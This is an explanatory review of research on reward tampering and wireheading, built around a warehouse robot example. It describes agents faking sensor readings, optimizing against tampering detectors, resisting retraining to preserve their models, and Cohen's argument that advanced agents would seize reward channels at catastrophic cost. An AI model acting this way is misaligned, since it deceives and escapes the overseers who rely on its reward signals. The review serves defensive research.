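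In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to part of the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without delivering anything.

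$\Theta^O$ is hard to protect the way current-reward-function optimization protects the reward function, because that method needs query access. The relation between the world and the sensor takes a state of the world as input, not a string of bits, and no program in the warehouse can report what the camera would show in an imagined warehouse. To predict that, the agent would need a model of the camera and its surroundings.

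### A photograph in front of the camera

Everitt and colleagues define $\Theta^O$ in terms of task-relevant features because tampering often leaves the sensor's relation to the full physical state unchanged. For example, when the robot holds a photograph up to a camera, the camera still correctly shows what is in front of it.

Let $B$ be the number of boxes packed, and let $H$ be 1 if a photograph of ten boxes covers the lens and 0 otherwise. The number of boxes in the image is

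$$O = \begin{cases} B & \text{if } H = 0 \\ 10 & \text{if } H = 1. \end{cases}$$

This equation holds whatever the robot does. If the modeler puts both $B$ and $H$ in the state, the relation between state and image never changes, so a variable for that relation stays the same when the robot tampers with the camera's view. If the modeler puts only $B$ in the state and makes $H$ part of $\Theta^O$, holding up the photograph changes $\Theta^O$. Both models describe the same warehouse. Even the earlier variable for whether the camera "has a clear view" worked only because it meant a clear view of the boxes, since a camera facing a photograph has a clear view of the photograph.

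The physical relation and the task-relevant relation can fail separately:

| Event | Image shows what is in front of the lens | Image shows how many boxes the robot packed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot packs boxes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot holds up a photograph | Yes | No |
| A program replays an old image | No | No |
| A program replaces each box with a neat icon | No | Yes |

Everitt and colleagues loosely define the relation by what would happen to the reward function's input if someone changed a task-relevant feature. If an engineer added a box behind the photograph, the camera's image wouldn't change, so the relation is broken. But if the engineer drew an eleventh box on the photograph, the image would change. The test gives the right answer only if the designer has already specified that packed boxes matter, not printed ones. For a robot that tests cameras by holding up printed charts,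 the same movement would be the task.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that combines broken sensors with a working sensor that receives misleading input. A short Python program creates a vault containing a diamond, then runs code that may protect or rob it. Finally, it measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of any object in the vault, and prints a description of the contents as a third measurement. In one program, the code overwrites the methods that report shine and contents, puts a rock as hard as a diamond in the vault, and removes the diamond. All three measurements still indicate a diamond. The hardness method is unchanged and correctly reports the rock's hardness. Roger and colleagues count all three measurements as tampered with because they define the truth as whether the vault contains a diamond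 object.

The boundary also affects whether an act counts as tampering or gaming. Everitt and colleagues call input tampering a kind of gaming, in which a corrupted input causes an unchanged reward function to give the wrong reward. The photograph exploits the reward process without changing it if the process consists only of the camera and the counting program, but changes it if the process also includes the line of sight between the lens and the boxes.

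### Shared and separate observations

If an agent chooses actions using the same observations that its reward function uses, it has a reason to keep them accurate. The path $O_t \to A_t \to R_{t+1}$ in the diagram shows this reason, since the observation helps the agent choose its next action, which affects its reward. When Ring and Orseau's goal seeker needs information from the world to survive, this reason conflicts with its incentive to alter its observations for reward.

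Suppose the warehouse robot has time to pack eight boxes and load five parcels. The camera counts the boxes, a floor scale counts the parcels, and each item earns one point. The robot needs to see to do either job. Taping the photograph to the camera earns 10 points, but if the robot has no other camera, it can no longer find the parcels.

| Cameras | Honest work | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and reward function share one | 8 + 5 = 13 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
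| Robot has its own | 8 + 5 = 13 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

Giving the robot its own camera therefore makes tampering the better choice, even though the reward function and the camera that feeds it are unchanged. An engineer might add the second camera just to help the robot navigate.

Sharing observations is a weak defense. A photograph of twenty boxes would still be the best option under either arrangement. An agent that can falsify only the part of the observation that affects its reward, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner can, loses no useful information.

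### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes judging outcomes by the agent's model of the world, not by its observations. The agent first learns a model $q$ from its history $h$ of observations and actions. It then computes its utility from the hidden states $z$ that the model considers possible:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

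The agent's history has to include its actions. A robot that remembers holding a photograph of ten boxes up to its camera can infer that the image is not evidence that ten boxes have been packed.

In Hibbard's main example, the world has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ and earns a reward of 1 at each step if it correctly guesses $r$, which it cannot see. Each value of $r$ copies the previous value of $s$, so the agent can predict $r$ by observing $s$. The agent also has a "delusion box" that can replace its observations with any values it chooses. But $s$ has a 1 percent chance of breaking its usual pattern at every step, so an agent that stops observing the real $s$ makes steadily worse guesses. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the delusion box.

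The example relies on the world being partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations, so it has no reason to keep its view clear. Hibbard gives worked examples but no proof for a broad class of agents.

The designer must also define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's agent receives a description, "the environment variable that is not observed", and matches it to a variable in the model it learns. The description might match no variable, or several. Hibbard expects designers of agents for the physical world to know enough to write workable descriptions, such as one that identifies a particular person and their health. This seems optimistic for the warehouse, where "number of boxes" could match boxes packed, boxes visible to the camera or boxes reported by the program. All three counts would agree throughout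 training if there were no tampering.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) refines the requirement by separating the inner state of the world from the agent's self-delusion. A utility function that depends only on the inner state gives the agent no incentive to delude itself. But if the utility function depends on the reward signal after the delusion has altered it, the agent gets the most utility from states in which the delusion fixes that signal at 1. Computing utility from a model is therefore not enough, because a model of the full state includes the photograph as well as the boxes. Hibbard has objected that model-based utility functions differ in spirit from the inner-state functions in this comparison.

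Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, acknowledges that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models would have simpler and more serious problems. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might die drying their hair. That is a fair answer for gross errors. It is less reassuring for a model that predicts almost everything well but whose "boxes" variable stands for boxes in the image. (Whether a trained agent comes to value the reading or the fact is a separate question.)

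### Belief-based and history-based rewards

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards. An agent that plans with a predictive model often keeps a belief state $B_t$, a summary of its history that it uses to predict future observations. The reward function takes this belief state as input, so the reward is $R(B_t; \Theta^R)$. After holding up the photograph, the robot still believes it has packed no boxes, and a reward function that interprets this belief correctly gives it no reward.

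The reward function might misread the belief. Suppose one predictive model represents 90 percent confidence that a box is packed as (0.9, 0.1), with "packed" first, and a later model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number as the probability of "packed" would now reward the opposite behavior. Either tampering or ordinary training could change the predictive model in this way.

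Changes to the agent's predictive model make it time-inconsistent (TI), just as changes to its reward function do. A TI-considering agent may try to preserve its predictive model, possibly by resisting further training. It could also let the model change if the reward function changed to match. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its later models. These results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model and beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions.

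Belief-based rewards also require the belief state to keep track of the task. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent a hidden fact only if that fact could affect a later observation. In the gridworld, the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake, so remembering where the real diamonds are helps it predict what it would then see. If a photograph permanently covered the warehouse camera and nothing else ever revealed the boxes, knowing their number would not improve any prediction. The designer can partly counter this by withholding reward until the evidence clearly shows that the robot has done the task, which gives the robot an incentive to gather that evidence.

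The other remedy, history-based rewards, computes reward from the complete record of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. The function rewards the agent only while the record matches that policy. In the gridworld, the policy is to step up, step right and then stop, so an agent that visits the tile that adds fake diamonds gets no further reward.

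This existence proof has little practical value, because a designer who already knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful reward function has to reward success by routes the designer didn't foresee, which requires inferring from the record whether the sensors were still reliable. A warehouse program might discount the camera's count after the log shows the robot holding a photograph up to the camera, but it would miss a method nobody had anticipated. The designer also needs to protect the program, since it can't penalize a robot that has replaced it.

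A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so history-based rewards can in principle handle every task that belief-based rewards can. But beliefs are shorter and contain whatever the agent uses to plan. Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine which kind of reward is easier to design or train.

### Detecting tampered measurements

All these remedies need a way to tell a good outcome from a sensor reading that only looks good. Researchers have studied this as a detection problem, hoping that a model able to predict tampered measurements also represents internally that tampering has occurred.

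Roger and colleagues built four text datasets for this purpose in 2023. One contains the vault programs, and the others contain stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target, texts altered according to a list of conditions, and programs judged by test cases. Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. The detector isn't given the true answers for the untrusted part. It has to separate real positives, where the measurements and the outcome are all good, from fake positives, where only the measurements are good. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

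Their best method on the stories, "probing for evidence of tamper", uses failed attempts at tampering. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something like tampering has probably happened. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on its internal activations to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones. A case where every measurement is good becomes suspect if its activations resemble those of the inconsistent cases. Several methods beat simple baselines on the vault programs, but none made significant progress on the programs judged by test cases, the dataset closest to a problem that developers would soon face.

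Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reused two of the datasets in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. In their runs, probing for evidence of tamper scored 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in the original work. They suspect the increase comes from small differences in how the underlying model was trained and warn against comparing the numbers directly.

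Their own method, ACE, doesn't use the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted cases and to disagree confidently on some of the others. One should learn to detect the diamond and the other to detect good measurements. The method relies on good outcomes nearly always producing good measurements, so where the classifiers disagree, the one that outputs "no" should be the one that detects the diamond. The stories include possible exceptions, in which another party tries to make it seem that the AI missed its target. ACE came within one percentage point of probing on the vault programs but did less well on the stories. It could be useful against an agent too skilled to leave failed attempts behind. However, ACE requires an estimate of how often the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set the minimum at 10 percent, which was roughly the actual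 rate of fake positives, but a developer wouldn't know that rate and would have to estimate it.

For the vault programs, these scores also leave out cases of tampering in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. Roger and colleagues excluded these cases because they reasoned that detecting either the missing diamond or the tampering would be enough to remove the incentive to tamper. A high score therefore doesn't show which of the two a method detects. In the warehouse, a detector of missing boxes would approve a robot that packed eight boxes but also taped a photograph to the lens, leaving the camera useless for the next shift.

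Related methods look for unusual processing inside a model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many such detectors on models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of at least 0.98 for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a language model's behavior. This result may not carry over to falsified measurements, which differ from backdoors.

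The researchers wrote or prompted the tampering in the vault programs and stories; no agent developed it to escape detection. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises a similar concern about methods for recovering what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Researchers have tested these methods on models that weren't built to resist them.

Evidence from physical sensors suggests that resistance to tampering matters. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) compares ways of detecting false data in networks that count pedestrians. Most modern detectors caught simple attacks such as replaying old readings. But when the false readings agreed with one another, every detector that looked only for statistical irregularities became much less accurate. All the methods did even worse when the attacker knew the detector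 and optimized against it.

Probing for evidence of tamper works by learning from measurements that disagree, so it would have particular trouble with false readings that agree. Training could also lead an agent to optimize against the detector, as an attacker would. If the warehouse robot loses reward whenever a detector flags its camera images, the detector has become part of the reward process, and training will favor any tampering that the detector misses.

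## Whether the agent values the signal or what it reports

The remedies described so far specify what the agent maximizes. A designer who trains an agent has less control over its goal, because the agent infers its goal from the rewards it received, and the same rewards can fit several goals.

### Two goals that fit the same rewards

Consider a reward box, a device that takes in observations $O_t$ and puts out a voltage, which the agent receives as its reward. Let $R_0$ be the function that the designers built the box to compute, and $R_t$ the function that it computes at time $t$. Nobody alters the box during training, so $R_t = R_0$ throughout. An agent trained on these rewards could have learned to maximize either

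$$\sum_t R_0(O_t) \quad \text{or} \quad \sum_t R_t(O_t).$$

The sum with $R_0$ is the total reward the original function would give for the agent's observations, while the sum with $R_t$ is the total the box actually outputs. Both fit every reward the agent has seen. They differ only once the agent can change the box, and training may be over by then.

The agent could also value something other than the two sums. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 when there is an apricot on a plate. During training, learning to make the reward 1 is the same as learning to put an apricot on the plate. Later, the agent might get the reward by fooling the human observer with fake apricots, taking over the button that controls the reward, changing how the button affects what it senses, or controlling the sensory channel directly. The agent could have learned to value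 any part of the reward process that a modeler could draw as a variable.

### How the designer's purpose decides what counts as wireheading

Pursuing the box's output is wireheading only if $R_0$ is the true reward, which depends on what the designers want. Suppose they want a high voltage from the box because it powers another device. The output is then the true goal, and $R_0$ only describes how the box is currently wired, so an agent that rewires the box to raise the voltage is serving the designers' goal.

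The same applies when a person provides the reward. Suppose an AI earns reward whenever a tester presses a button, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. If the press was supposed to show that the AI had behaved well, this is wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome inspector whom the designers want to satisfy and send home, the same software has done what they wanted by tricking him.

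Some cases have no sharp boundary even when the purpose is clear. An AI that has to raise atmospheric pressure could build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air, which looks like wireheading. If the domes grow and merge until one covers the Earth, the AI has raised the pressure of the atmosphere. One proposed definition therefore reserves "wireheading" for taking over a measuring system much smaller than the thing it measures. This definition classifies typical cases well, but it requires someone to specify what the system is supposed to measure.

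A complete wiring diagram of the box would therefore not show which goal is correct. The designers have to get their own judgment into the agent somehow.

### Separating the goals in training

Designers can write $R_0$ into the agent and train it to maximize that function explicitly. The agent then gains nothing by changing the box, which is needed only as a training aid. But the designers must be able to write the function down.

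Alternatively, the agent could treat its training rewards as evidence about the correct function. It might take the box apart to learn what the box computes. If it found that a wire splits, it would have to interpret the split as the designers do. In the terms used earlier for consistent models, it would need the right translation $\tau$ from physical parts to abstract values.

Designers can also make the goals disagree during training, for example by unplugging the box for a while and giving rewards by hand. Michael Cohen discusses a version of this in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose the designers press a button to mark a reward as false. The agent could still learn to maximize the signal "whenever nobody is pressing the button", which fits the new data too. Each such exception makes the unwanted goal somewhat more complicated.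 Cohen thinks enough of them might stop an agent from considering that goal, and would like researchers to study this.

All these methods leave the observations open to tampering, because an agent that maximizes $R_0$ still gains by putting a photograph in front of the camera. Designers could try to extend the methods to the wider world by defining reward in terms of people, coffee cups and other familiar things. They would need to use examples to teach the agent where these concepts apply. A hand covered in hot coffee is still part of a person, for instance, but a hand long detached from its owner is not. The agent could also ask people about unclear cases, and they may answer more consistently about what counts as a spill than about their values. But the examples are less likely to cover every case that matters as the environment becomes more complex and the agent more capable.

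### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to find out which goal is correct, and that what it found would lead it to tamper with its reward channel. To set aside the problem of measuring the wrong thing, their example uses a magic device that always correctly reports how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1 on its screen. A camera films the screen, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

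The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The reward could equal the number on the screen (Cohen's "distal" hypothesis) or the number the camera sees (his "proximal" hypothesis, so named because the camera is closer to the agent). The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera with a different number from the one on the screen.

| Situation | Screen hypothesis predicts | Camera hypothesis predicts | Agent receives |
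|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a screen showing 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper marked "1" in front of the camera | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The result contradicts the screen hypothesis. An agent that wants as much reward as possible now has a reason to control what the camera sees, even though the device itself is perfect.

The agent could also refute the camera hypothesis by changing the output of the program that reads the image, because its reward would then follow the program instead of the camera. But no observation can refute the general hypothesis that the designers are satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. Somebody or something has sent every reward the agent observes, so this hypothesis fits by construction. Even a correction from the designers wouldn't refute it, because the correction would reach the agent as another message.

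The agent doesn't need to think the camera hypothesis likely in order to test it. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and successful tampering earns 1. The agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $p$ and cares about the next $n$ steps. If the hypothesis is true, testing it and then continuing to tamper gains 0.4 per step. If it is false, the test wastes one step of honest work, at a cost of 0.6. The test is worthwhile if

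$$0.4\,p\,n > 0.6\,(1-p).$$

With a probability of 1 percent, this holds for any agent that looks at least 149 steps ahead. An agent that cares about only five steps would need a probability above 23 percent. This calculation assumes nobody interrupts the tampering. Cohen makes the general point in an online comment that a farsighted agent would probably try wireheading "just in case", even if the intended goal seems quite a bit more plausible, as long as the agent gave up little by testing it.

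### The assumptions and their critics

The full argument rests on six assumptions. In the interview, Cohen also describes conditions under which most of them could fail.

| Assumption | When it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Its task is narrow enough to do without working out what the goal is |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognizes the value of information | Someone deliberately designs it otherwise, as Cohen has done in theoretical work |
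| It doesn't start out overwhelmingly confident in the intended source of reward | The physical explanation is far more complicated, as in chess |
| Experiments are cheap | It cares only about the next few rewards |
| Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward | It is sealed in with the person who rewards it until its task ends |
| It can defeat less capable opponents whenever winning is possible | It is not much more capable than the people who oppose it |

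The first four assumptions imply that the agent would run the experiment and gain an incentive to tamper. The other two extend the conclusion to a catastrophe. An agent already almost certain of maximum reward could always use more resources to become slightly more certain, for example by building defenses against comets, while people would need some of the same resources to grow food. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns probabilities to the assumptions and puts the overall risk of such a catastrophe above 35 percent.

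Some critics accept that an advanced agent would think of the camera hypothesis but deny that it would act on it. A monk, for example, might realize that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but refuse them because they would change what he cares about. The broader objection is that training by reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward. Whether it does depends partly on what one counts as the agent.

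Cohen replied on Hear This Idea that some tasks require an agent to learn its goal while it works. An agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. The agent may be able to interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls it "reward". This answers the monk example only for agents that are still unsure of their goal, and the monk already has one.

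Critics also point to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without making most people care about it directly. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on what has happened. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations. That makes training more likely than evolution to produce reward maximizers, but it doesn't show that training will.

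The assumption about initial confidence is probably the most important one, because the training data can't show whether it holds. Cohen accepts that the assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on Earth is simulating the game and could be hacked, so the program would never test the second hypothesis. An agent that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work can represent the camera hypothesis with little extra complexity. The argument is therefore stronger for general-purpose agents than for specialized ones.

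The paper test also works only while the agent receives rewards. A language model usually receives none after training. It might instead treat a user's praise as evidence about its goal, and Cohen thinks such an agent would have a similar reason to control what it hears.

### Corrupt rewards and an impossibility result

An agent that received 1 while the screen showed 0.6 could keep the screen hypothesis by supposing that the paper had corrupted its reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that can make this supposition. Their corrupt-reward MDP has a true reward function $\dot R$ and a corruption function $C$, which can act differently in each state. In state $s$, the agent observes

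$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower state and leaves the reward unchanged in ordinary states. The model covers bugs, faulty sensors and deliberate tampering because $C$ merges everything between the true reward and the agent's input into one function.

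The researchers measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for the world it is in. Let $\mathcal M$ be the class of worlds the agent might face. If it includes every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi'),$$

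where $\mathrm{Reg}$ is the worst-case regret over the class. In other words, no policy can have less than half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which the true reward of every state is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption compensates so that the observed rewards stay the same. With the warehouse rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, one such pair is:

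| | Packing | Overwriting the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward in the ordinary world | 0.8 | 0 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0.2 | 1 |

The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it always packs, it loses nothing in the ordinary world but 0.8 per shift in the mirror world. If it always overwrites the counter, these losses are reversed. If it divides its shifts equally between the two, it loses an average of 0.4 per shift in each world, half the worst loss. The mirror world is less perverse than it sounds, because its designers resemble those who wanted the voltage from the reward box.

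Everitt and colleagues find this result unsurprising, since unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They then assume that only a few states can be corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true reward. Even then, in some classes of worlds, an agent that tries to maximize true reward, using observed reward only as evidence, does almost as badly as possible. Its average regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with ten such states it approaches 0.9 out of a possible 1.

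This happens because the agent explores every state, settles on the one whose observed reward seems the best evidence of high true reward, and stays there. In some world with identical observations, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while the state that looked worst has the highest. The agent never learns of its mistake because it gets information about a state's reward only while in that state.

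These results show that an agent can model the true reward as a separate variable and still fail to learn it. They are worst-case results for worlds constructed to be difficult, so a typical agent may not fail this badly. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* reaches the related conclusion that rewards depending on a hidden state are in general unlearnable, even in worlds without traps.

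Everitt and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the problem. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, an agent can choose at random among states with high observed reward instead of always seeking the highest. Designers can also use decoupled feedback, which gives the agent information about a state's reward while the agent is in a different state.

### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* takes a different approach, restricting which actions the agent may choose. The paper represents three stages of the reward separately. An unknown true utility function $u^*$ rates the state $s$. The rating is an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, which a chess judge might announce after a game. A delusion function $d_s$, which stands for any tampering with the sensors, then turns it into the reward the agent observes:

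$$r = d_s(\check r).$$

If nobody has tampered, $d_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, $d_s$ turns every inner reward into 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(s \mid a)$ and $B(r \mid s)$ are its predictions of which state an action will lead to and which reward it will observe there. $C(u)$ is the probability it gives to each possible utility function. An ordinary reinforcement learner uses only the predictions and maximizes

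$$V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r r\,B(r \mid s).$$

A value reinforcement learner uses the observed reward to update its beliefs about utility, and then rates the state by those beliefs:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r).$$

Making the agent value what the reward signal reports, rather than the signal, is not enough to stop it from tampering. The agent takes a reward of $r$ in state $s$ to mean that $u(s) = r$, so the reward and the inferred utility are always equal. It now tampers to get evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy, rather than to get a high reward.

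The paper illustrates this with a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program chooses to lose and fix its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 in a lost position fits only the function under which losing is good, so the program expects to become certain of that function. It therefore assigns this plan a value of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

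To prevent this, the agent may take an action only if, in every state $s$ that the action might lead to and for every reward $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

Here $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability the agent assigns to the true utility of $s$ being $r$. In the lost position with the fixed sensor, the program is certain to observe 1 but assigns a probability of only 1/3 to the state being worth 1, so the constraint rules out the plan. With a working sensor, losing has a value of $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the program prefers the neutral position.

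For all permitted actions, the value simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent has no incentive to distort it. It can still learn from rewards, but it can't choose an action to shift its expected beliefs in a particular direction. The paper compares this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside should not by itself change one's estimate of the chance that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives a related example of an algorithm that earns reward when a user enters the correct password, and so has an incentive to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it.

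An agent that maximized the simplified formula would never learn. If it updated $C(u)$ after each reward and then maximized the new version, it would be time-inconsistent and so have a reason to resist learning. The constraint avoids both problems because the agent plans with the beliefs it will have after the reward arrives.

The paper tests the idea in a toy world with five inner states, each combined with four possible delusions. The ordinary learner always chose a state whose delusion gave the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constraint meant the value learner could choose only states without delusion.

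Unlike some methods, this one doesn't require the designer to list which actions count as tampering. But the two sets of beliefs have to agree wherever the sensors work properly. One way to ensure this is to find a few states that are certainly free of tampering and calculate $C(u)$ from the agent's predictions there. In the toy world, two well-chosen states were enough to distinguish ten utility functions. Knowing that certain states are free of tampering is the kind of outside information that the impossibility result shows an agent needs.

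It is unclear how well the method would work for a trained system, because the learned probabilities would rarely match exactly and the paper does not establish how much disagreement the method can tolerate. The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The constraint also permits some tampering that gains the agent nothing. For example, the chess program could reach the neutral position and fix its sensor at 0, because the reward there would be 0 anyway.

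### Evaluating outcomes inside the planner

Abram Demski, in work on what he calls "stable pointers to value", focuses on where an agent's evaluation takes place. An agent that receives reward treats the evaluator as part of the world and predicts what it will output. An agent with a utility function inside its planning process instead feeds each predicted outcome to that function and compares the results. Its value for an action is

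$$V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\,u(s),$$

which contains no reward signal.

Suppose both agents consider a plan to rewire the warehouse counter so that it always reads 10. The agent that receives reward scores the plan 10. The other agent scores it 0, as in current-reward-function optimization, because the plan packs no boxes. The two agents can have the same scoring program and make the same predictions about the warehouse. They differ only in whether they predict the program's output or use it to choose.

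A diagram with only the counter and its program can't represent this difference. The modeler also has to show which evaluator the agent plans with, as a variable separate from the copy in the warehouse.

Placing the function inside the planner works if designers can write down what they want. For more complicated goals, they may have to refer the agent to something outside it, such as a person's judgment. This reference is the "pointer" in Demski's phrase. If the warehouse robot's utility function is "whatever the manager approves of", the evaluator is again outside the planner, where the robot can influence it. The robot could satisfy that function by packing boxes well or by getting the manager to say yes some other way.

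## Deciding what counts as the agent

Placing an evaluator inside the planner assumes that everyone agrees where the agent ends. The warehouse robot might have a chip that converts the register's bits into the number its training algorithm uses, and engineers could disagree about whether that chip belongs to the robot or to the reward process. The diagrams so far took the agent as given and divided up the rest of the system. The modeler also chooses where to draw the line between the agent and its reward process, and that choice can change which incentives a model predicts.

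### Two boundaries for one learner

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, describes programs that learn to play Atari games. The game's screen has more detail than the program needs, so engineers usually add a step that shrinks each image before a neural network uses it to rate the possible actions. That step can count as part of the environment or the agent. The program runs the same way in either case, but its theoretical target, the optimal value function, changes. This function gives the highest total reward an agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. The state is the shrunken image if the step belongs to the environment, and the full screen if it belongs to the agent.

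Jiang's smallest example has a single action and two equally common situations, A and B. The action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it can only estimate 0.5 for both. If the environment blurs them together before the learner sees them, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the estimate is exactly right. If the agent blurs them together, the correct values are 1 and 0, and the estimate is off by 0.5 each time.

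A standard theorem guarantees that the learned policy earns at least

$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}.$$

Here $v^*$ is the value of the best policy, $C$ depends on how well the training data cover the possible actions, $\epsilon$ is the error from fitting the data, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared error of the best available estimate. With $C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the guarantee is 0.5 if the environment does the blurring and $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$ if the agent does it. The policy earns 0.5 in both cases because it has only one action.

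Theorists often assume that the learner's candidate functions include the optimal one. In this example, the assumption holds under only one of the two boundaries, and Jiang proves that no fixed amount of ordinary data is enough to check it in general. Many learning algorithms don't depend on the boundary, because they use states only as inputs to the same functions. The average reward from running a given policy doesn't depend on it either.

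The best policy does depend on the boundary. In a game adapted from another of Jiang's examples, the player wins a prize at the end with probability $p$, and good play raises $p$ from one half toward 1. The same game could end with two doors, where the prize is behind the left door with probability $p$ and otherwise behind the right one. A player who can't see behind the doors should play well and then choose the left one. A player who can see behind them always wins and has no reason to play well beforehand, so the other player would learn nothing from recordings of this one.

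Jiang moves only the processing of observations across the boundary, not the reward. Moving part of the reward process also changes how to describe tampering. A robot that writes to the warehouse register is interfering with its surroundings if the register belongs to the environment, but changing its own memory if the register belongs to the robot. Majha and colleagues' definition of wirehead vulnerability doesn't determine which description is right, because it takes the agent's actions and observations as given.

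Reinforcement learning theory offers little guidance on what counts as the agent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but not of an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices the observer makes. They start from an account in which an agent has four properties, and argue that each property requires such a choice.

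| Property of an agent | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | What belongs to it | A stick can count as part of the person who holds it or as a separate object |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to include | A causal model may identify an agent with one set of variables and none with another |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° behaves as if 20° were its goal |
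| It adapts its behavior to that goal | Which changes in behavior count | A fixed policy responds to its inputs, but its rule for responding never changes |

The claim about goals draws on a known problem in inferring goals from behavior. A reward function that is always zero fits any behavior, because no action does better than another. An observer needs another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to pick out a meaningful goal.

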